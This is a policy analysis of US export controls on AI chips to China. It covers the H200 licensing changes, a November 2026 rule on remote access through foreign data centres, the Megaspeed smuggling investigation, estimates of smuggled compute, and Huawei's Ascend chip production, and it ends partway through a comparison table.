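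### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the loosening "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Phenomenal World (2025) reported. The political climate had changed abruptly since March, when the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy and no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American hardware.

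Washington was also dismantling the AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger scheme that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled some model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The replacement took 18 months.

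According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the May 2025 announcement left a loophole in the controls for shipments to Chinese companies' operations outside China. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement for these buyers. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many chips they had bought by then, and the guidance let data centres keep using those chips.

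Sales to China became easier in January 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just under the TPP limit, so regulators may have set the limit to include it. The bandwidth limit suggests that they had noticed the H20's high memory bandwidth.

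The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. For each product, such as the H200, total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.

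The easier policy applied only to chips sent from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial stayed in place for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for an H200 in Shenzhen than in Johor, where American officials could more easily have checked what the company was doing.

BIS used its discretion to approve the shipment of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Actual deliveries may have been much lower. The computing power approved also depends on the mix of chips, since an H200 has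 nearly seven times the TPP of an H20.

### The rule of November 2026

By then, Chinese companies had less need to own chips, because they could legally rent the ones they were barred from buying. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, was already renting access to restricted A100 chips. The practice grew, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 B200s with a Japanese provider.

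The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the new rule in mid-November. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. Rhodium Group calls it a coup by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Days before the rule came out, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

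President Trump was due in China the same week. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported divisions in the administration over chip sales and preparations for a Chinese response. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the rule runs to 132 pages and that the Commerce Department used its powers under a 2018 law to skip the usual advance notice and comment. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

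#### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

The main clause of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an "end-use control", which depends on what the buyer will do with the chips. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The rule requires sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

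"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Based on the figures in the table, that is about 758 H100s or H200s, or 333 B200s. Tencent's order in Japan is 45 times the threshold. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that Tan describes, was using around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) in Indonesia, roughly seven times the threshold. Tan considers this enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too little to train one.

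A company just below the limit could still train a model that was good by 2024 standards. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model behind R1, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which would take five months on 758 chips. The threshold would, however, keep a Chinese laboratory from training a 2026 frontier model on one rented cluster.

The rule adds together the chips in "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, so a buyer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting an order between them. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence once it starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold. The rule also covers chips built into foreign equipment, because the usual exemption for goods with little American content does not apply.

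Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions".

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product for each user, because it considers them harmless. But these systems run on the same chips as language models, and the companies that most need them include ByteDance and Alibaba, which also build language models. Keeping the exemption limited to recommender systems will require someone to monitor how the chips are used, and Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run.

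#### Five countries, and the foundries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies to all customers except companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, which are exempt as long as the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The exemption doesn't extend to the data-centre clause, so the American company would still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

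BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions and a lower standing in the American control system. The companies involved could lose access to American goods or end up on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled items only under licence.

The controls also cover foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese designer that can't buy an H200 might have a comparable chip made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tried to prevent this by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could establish otherwise. For example, they could show that the designer had American approval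 or that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

The November rule removes some of these options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The Bureau of Industry and Security is still deciding which designers to approve, and in April 2026 it extended the application deadline to the end of the year.

#### What the rule leaves open

How strict the rule is will depend on how BIS handles licence applications. It will review those from data centres case by case, the same standard under which it approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China itself. Without changing the rule's text, officials could refuse every application to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, or approve them one at a time to use the licences as leverage. It is strange to require a licence for 758 rented H200s while licensing Tencent to buy 150,000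 chips outright.

The rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exports and, as Tan points out, a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. Some in Washington may not mind, since American intelligence agencies can legally collect information about foreigners overseas from American cloud providers.

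Separate rentals are another gap. If a Chinese laboratory rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies, none of the ten seems to cross the threshold. Training one large model across ten sites would be slow and awkward, but the laboratory could run a finished model or do many small experiments without that difficulty.

The legality of earlier data-centre deals is also in dispute. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on these rules, calls some of the rule's statements about it "contestable".

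### Bills in Congress

Congress could close the gap in American controls by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine exports to include remote use of controlled technology. The bill would give BIS authority over data centres at home and abroad, with civil and criminal penalties, but would let BIS decide whether to use that authority. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised one. The Senate counterpart is sponsored by Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

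*Beyond Chips*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, discusses several bills on export controls. The Forum says American controls have usually been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, so foreign suppliers can take the business that American companies give up. The MATCH Act would address this by pressing allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location, since the Bureau of Industry and Security cannot track large numbers of them. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip sales to China much as it reviews arms sales.

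Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced under the new Democratic majority.

### The argument over selling

Supporters of tight controls argue that China is shorter of compute than of any other input to AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that the number could reach millions by 2030. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who served in the Trump administration, argues that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. On this view, every H200 sold to China fills a need that China can't meet itself. Supporters who expect self-improving AI soon also want to use America's lead while it lasts.

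Opponents, most prominently Nvidia, reply that China will get chips either way. They argue that American sales keep Chinese developers writing software for Nvidia's hardware and leave Washington with something it can threaten to withdraw. Without those sales, the revenue goes to Huawei, which can spend it on better chips. Tan, who unlike Nvidia does not sell chips, similarly argues that the United States can cut off cloud access only once, and might do better to save that threat until Chinese AI looks more dangerous.

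Tan also expects retaliation. When the United States extended its controls to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and the two sides then agreed to a one-year truce.

Much of this depends on whether American sales displace Chinese chips or add to them. The dependence argument assumes that they displace them. If a Chinese company that buys 100,000 H200s buys that many fewer Huawei chips, Huawei loses revenue and experience. But if Chinese factories can't meet demand, Huawei can already sell everything it makes, and the H200s are extra compute. Beijing's behaviour also counts against the argument, because a government that limits its companies' purchases to protect Huawei is unlikely to let China become dependent on American chips. According to Tan, Beijing has increasingly required technology companies to adopt domestic chips, responded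 coolly to the offer of H200s and reportedly considered import restrictions of its own.

The evidence is also a problem for supporters of controls, because Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones through four years of controls. But Chinese laboratories had H800s for the first of those years and rented Nvidia's best chips for much of the rest, so this apparent failure shows little about what controls would do if the United States enforced them.

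The H200 policy attempts a compromise by letting China buy chips a generation behind the best, in limited numbers and with revenue-sharing arrangements. Critics in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* suspect that it combines the disadvantages of restricting sales and allowing them, with American companies helping to finance their own replacement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* judges that the sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and therefore better frontier models.

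### What enforcement could change by 2030

Rhodium Group bases its estimates of the American lead in compute on two scenarios. The estimates compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In the transactional scenario, Trump strikes a deal that directs Chinese rentals through the big American cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the United States polices remote access and smuggling strictly and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium then varies how quickly China expands its own chip production. The figures show how many times larger American compute would be:

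| | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip output | 2030, strong Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional deal | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium puts the gap in 2027 at 6 without stricter enforcement, and stricter enforcement would double it. By 2030, the gap depends as much on China's factories as on American policy. With stricter enforcement, it would be either 17 or 5, depending on those factories.

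These figures also allow a rough test of Nvidia's argument. Suppose Chinese production takes off only if the United States enforces its controls, as Nvidia claims. The ratio in 2030 is then 5 under either a deal with weak Chinese output or enforcement with strong output, but enforcement would have given the United States a much larger lead in 2027. If controls increase Chinese production less than Nvidia believes, enforcement also gives the United States a larger lead in 2030.

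A compute ratio leaves out harms such as lost sales and a cut-off of rare earths. If China developed strong chip production of its own, it would be beyond the reach of American controls after 2030, which is the outcome Nvidia warns about. How much that matters depends on when the contest is decided. Someone who expects self-improving AI within a year or two will care most about the 2027 column, while someone who expects gradual progress over decades will care more about the years after 2030.

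Both of Rhodium's scenarios also assume that the United States stops smuggling and unregulated rentals, which it has not managed so far. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that checks on physical chips already strain BIS's resources. Rhodium thinks neither policy is the most likely outcome. It expects the United States to stay somewhere between the two because of fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of technology advisers in the White House. It expects Beijing to keep building its own chips regardless.

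## Megaspeed: smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies get round the American controls in two ways. Smugglers move chips into China. Data centres abroad rent chips to Chinese customers, which was largely lawful until the November 2026 rule. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, took part in the smuggling.

### Fifty thousand chips to account for

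Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese games company. It took its current name in March 2023, five months after the first controls, and Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, became its managing director. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, and that Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia (cited in Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*).

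Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Much of the public suspicion comes from this gap. The other 50,000 or so chips may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's own model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

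The chips that Nvidia did find could serve Chinese customers without leaving Southeast Asia. Liang reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's company in Singapore, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If Alibaba was helping to pay for servers in Malaysia, that suggests renting more than smuggling, since a company that can lawfully use chips there has little reason to pay someone to move them.

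Smuggled and rented chips each supplied a large share of China's AI compute. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access to rented chips supplies a quarter of it, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary reposted by ChinaTechNews. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips equal about a third of China's compute. If Epoch AI's total leaves out rented chips, the two routes together supplied about half of the compute Chinese companies use.

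### The investigation and the pause

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore's police and customs began their own in February 2025, over suspected false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. In May, American investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, officials and Singaporean law enforcement inspected Megaspeed in person, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month.

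Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later told senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look at "some of the boxes". He also said he had known of the American investigation since 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia therefore kept Megaspeed as a customer for at least five months after he learned of it.

Accounts conflict over why the Commerce Department's inquiry paused. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The inquiry then stopped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department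 Request* (2026) attributes the pause to prosecutors, and the Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

Both accounts could be true, because regulators often stand aside when prosecutors take over a case. But Rhodium Group also cites reports that for months Commerce held up a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Democrats in Congress are looking into whether Nvidia's contacts with officials influenced the investigation, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

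Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence of any offence by Alice Huang. But they found that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore barred her from returning.

### November and December 2026

In early November, news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), and that American officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence. The relationship mattered to the inquiry because she had been an executive at a major customer under investigation. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November at the board's request. Four days later, the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed that the case against Megaspeed was now criminal.

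Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, citing input from senior levels of the American government. Hours later, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Alibaba's Apex, to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not assert that any had occurred. Commerce will review applications to supply the companies under a presumption of denial. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the listing came too late to affect the purchases in question, though it may make spare parts hard to get.

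Huang then testified before two House committees for 11 hours on 1 December and before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his prepared statement for the House, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said that by the end of that day Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached the country (quoted in Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Huang told the senators the same: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

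That is an admission that smuggling happens, which Nvidia had long denied, but not that Nvidia broke the law or that Megaspeed did the smuggling. Huang maintains that Nvidia complied with the rules and never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. He disputes that Alice Huang was a Chinese asset, and he told senators that he gave her no confidential information and that the government never briefed him about her (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. According to Public Trust Tracker, no charges in the case were public as of 1 December.

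Lawmakers are now examining what the government told Nvidia about Megaspeed. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed. If that is true, Nvidia has a stronger defence and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has more to explain, because his department had suspected Megaspeed since 2024. The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

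### How many chips reached China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so all totals are estimates based on indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B200 counts as a little over two.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the supplier side, it added up the diversions alleged in court documents and news reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, guessing that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. This gave 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sold in a year (204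 to 12,000) and got about 700,000.

The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that the agreement is unsurprising. The supplier-side figure also depends heavily on the allegations against Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, which account for 252,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents. No court has yet ruled on either allegation.

The seller-based method comes from CNAS (2025), which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. As one check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among the listings that gave stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400, which implied roughly 100,000 H100s on offer. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. A dealer can advertise chips it does not have, and several dealers can advertise the same ones.

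*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the highest estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells supply-chain data. SemiAnalysis compares the chips leaving factories with those that data centres outside China report having installed, and infers that many of the missing chips are in China.

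Most of SemiAnalysis's sources are private, but it offers trade statistics as public support. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures, and ordinary servers lawfully take that route too. Prices are better evidence, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary ones. The firm values this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

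Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of chips smuggled on that one route.

The $10 billion figure that circulated during the hearings has the weakest basis. The Fortune commentary opens with it but does not explain how it was derived.

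If 1.5 gigawatts is the power the servers draw at full load, it is enough to run about 1.2 million H100s or 840,000 B200s. This assumes eight chips per server, with each H100 server drawing about 10.2 kilowatts and each B200 server about 14.3, or 1.3 and 1.8 kilowatts per chip. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers cooling and other overhead equal to 25% of the servers' power, the totals fall to about 940,000 H100s or 670,000 B200s.

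| Estimate | Period | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (range 20,000 to 800,000) |
| ChinaTechNews, $10 billion | not given | 300,000, at Megaspeed's average of $34,000 per chip |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 466,000 (range 211,000 to 1.1 million) |
| Nanos and colleagues, 1.5 gigawatts | to late 2026 | 670,000 to 1.2 million |

The last two rows differ partly because they end a year apart. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. Adding those to Epoch AI's 466,000 gives about 690,000, near the bottom of the SemiAnalysis range. SemiAnalysis also believes the largest flow is re-exported from the United States, which the Malaysian figures would miss.

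### Prosecutions

Under the Trump administration, American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to the departments' joint statement. In the largest case, the Justice Department accuses Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went on to China but specifies only $510 million worth, shipped in April and May 2025.

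In a much smaller case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). Epoch AI counts 1,776 of those chips as having reached China. In the same operation, agents seized more than $50 million of chips and detained two other men, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). The US Department of Justice has separately charged four people in Florida over exports between September 2023 and November 2025.

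Singapore prosecutes the fraud involved in chip deals. The Singapore Police Force (2026) announced new fraud and money-laundering charges in July against people connected with the Aperia group of companies, which Epoch AI associates with about 10,000 H100s. But a fraud case can prove that a buyer deceived a supplier without proving where the servers ended up. According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, its minister admitted that the country has "no visibility beyond our borders" and had to ask Malaysia and the United States for information.

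### What would catch the next Megaspeed

Better customer checks would be the cheapest improvement. Liang's newspaper visited the registered address of Megaspeed's parent company and found an interior design firm. The Commerce Department itself approved H200 sales to a Chinese company whose registered office was empty, according to New York Times reporting cited in the Fortune commentary. Such signs ought to delay an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars, even though they don't prove smuggling. House Republicans say Huang did not know or could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed.

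Nvidia replies that it cannot control chips once they pass to server makers, data centres and cloud companies. It has also called grey-market resale "a burden on our business, not a benefit", as Sophia (2024) reported. The first point has some force, but the second is harder to accept because Nvidia gets paid wherever a chip ends up. A legal duty on cloud companies to identify their customers would reduce reliance on what Nvidia knows, and it is the only remedy here aimed at rentals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such a scheme Washington cannot tell how Chinese companies use American compute.

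More inspectors would help with smuggling, though smugglers have learned to deceive them. Gregory Allen, a specialist in chip controls, cited a report in testimony to Congress that smugglers warned of an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. More inspectors also would not have settled the government's internal dispute over whether to list Megaspeed.

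Location verification would replace the serial number with something harder to copy. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal can outrun light, so the time t of the round trip limits the chip's distance d:

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Johor, in southern Malaysia, within 5 milliseconds can be at most 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a reply from there would need at least 17 milliseconds. The method works only if the key stays secret. It cannot locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected, though inspectors could visit sites whose chips stop responding. Negotiators might one day use the method to verify a treaty.

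Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has already deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. The company has been less willing to accept legally required hardware controls. Its security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that backdoors and "kill switches" would give hackers a way in. This is a good objection to a switch that lets an outsider disable a chip, but a much weaker one to a check that only determines the chip's location, although foreign customers may dislike that too.

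Rewards for whistleblowers would bring in evidence that inspectors and software miss, because moving thousands of servers takes brokers, drivers, warehouse staff and engineers who could report it. American law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of an illegal export, so a reward of 10% of the penalty on a $50 million shipment could be as much as $10 million. A large American server maker can pay such a fine, but a front company in Singapore may have no money left by the time anyone finds it, which would make the penalty hard to collect.

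None of the measures against smuggling would stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in Malaysia, so the November rule matters more for rentals. It had effects within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks suspended loans for related projects, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Those second-hand chips will need monitoring because smugglers will want to buy them.

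## Huawei, rare earths and China's answer to the controls

China has answered the American controls by making its own AI chips and by threatening to withhold minerals that American factories need. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of the AI compute produced in China, so how well its Ascend chips do is a fair guide to the whole industry. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon, Huawei's nearest domestic rival, aimed to make half a million chips in 2026 but depends on the same factories as Huawei.

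### How Huawei makes an Ascend

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers. Much of the gap exists because Huawei had to design a chip that Chinese factories could produce.

China's main chip manufacturer is SMIC, in Shanghai. Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography, and the finest circuits require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it is barred from selling them to China. SMIC instead uses an older type of machine and exposes each layer several times to get finer patterns, which is slow and expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as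 the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Huawei's Ascend chips take around eight months to make from a blank wafer, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips.

SMIC also has to throw away many of the dies (single pieces of silicon) that it prints. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the yield, or share of dies without a defect, is

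$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres yields only 12% on a die of 800. At the same defect rate, the formula gives 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950. More of the small dies fit on a wafer too, so SMIC would get over three times as many good ones. The 70% is an assumption, and manufacturers can often rescue a flawed die by switching off the damaged part, but the formula shows why Huawei chose smaller dies. The cost was a weaker chip. Epoch AI's production totals imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 about 0.5.

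Huawei could previously use large dies because many of them came from Taiwan. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of them from TSMC, in breach of American controls.

### The memory shortage

SMIC can now make more Ascend dies than Huawei can use, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, with thousands of connections between them. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

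Patel and colleagues calculated that Chinese companies had bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped seven million of these in December 2024, after Washington announced controls on HBM but before companies had to comply. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only just begun to produce HBM in quantity. In the 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC, which is good evidence that HBM was China's worst shortage.

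Huawei got round part of the problem by making two versions of the 950. The 950PR has slower memory, which is easier to find, and handles the first stage of answering a user, when the model reads the prompt. That stage needs a lot of calculation but little traffic to and from memory. The 950DT gets the scarce HBM and writes the answer. Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 is 1.5 million chips:

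| Chip | Source of memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans, but other estimates are much lower. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make only about 300,000 chips in 2026 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 for chips using Chinese HBM. The overall estimates differ mainly because the foreign stockpile lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected, and because they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading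 models.

Some of the confusion about Huawei's output comes from counting dies as chips. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* gave a target of 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across Huawei's range. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 910Cs.

The 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year equals 23 million H100s, so Huawei's is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% on the most favourable assumptions. But Nvidia supplies the whole world, so for Chinese buyers it is more useful to compare Huawei's output with the other chips they can get. If Nanos and colleagues are right that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, smugglers have brought in at least as much computing power as Huawei will produce this year.

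Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's. As the memory shortage eases, SMIC's inability to print smaller transistors will matter more. Huawei hopes to get around this limit by stacking one layer of circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports a 54% gain in transistor density on a phone chip this year. However, the first Ascend made this way isn't due until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

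Forecasts of Huawei's failure deserve some caution, given how far the 300,000 figure fell short. The company has moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

### Joining many weak chips together

Large AI models run and train on many chips at once, so Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, and each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same with 384 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix draws about 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's GB200 rack about 145. The last column of this table scales the CloudMatrix down until its computing power equals that of the Nvidia rack:

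| | Nvidia GB200 rack | CloudMatrix 384 | Ascends needed to match the Nvidia rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 230 |
| Quadrillion 16-bit operations per second | 180 | 300 | 180 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 145 | 559 | 335 |

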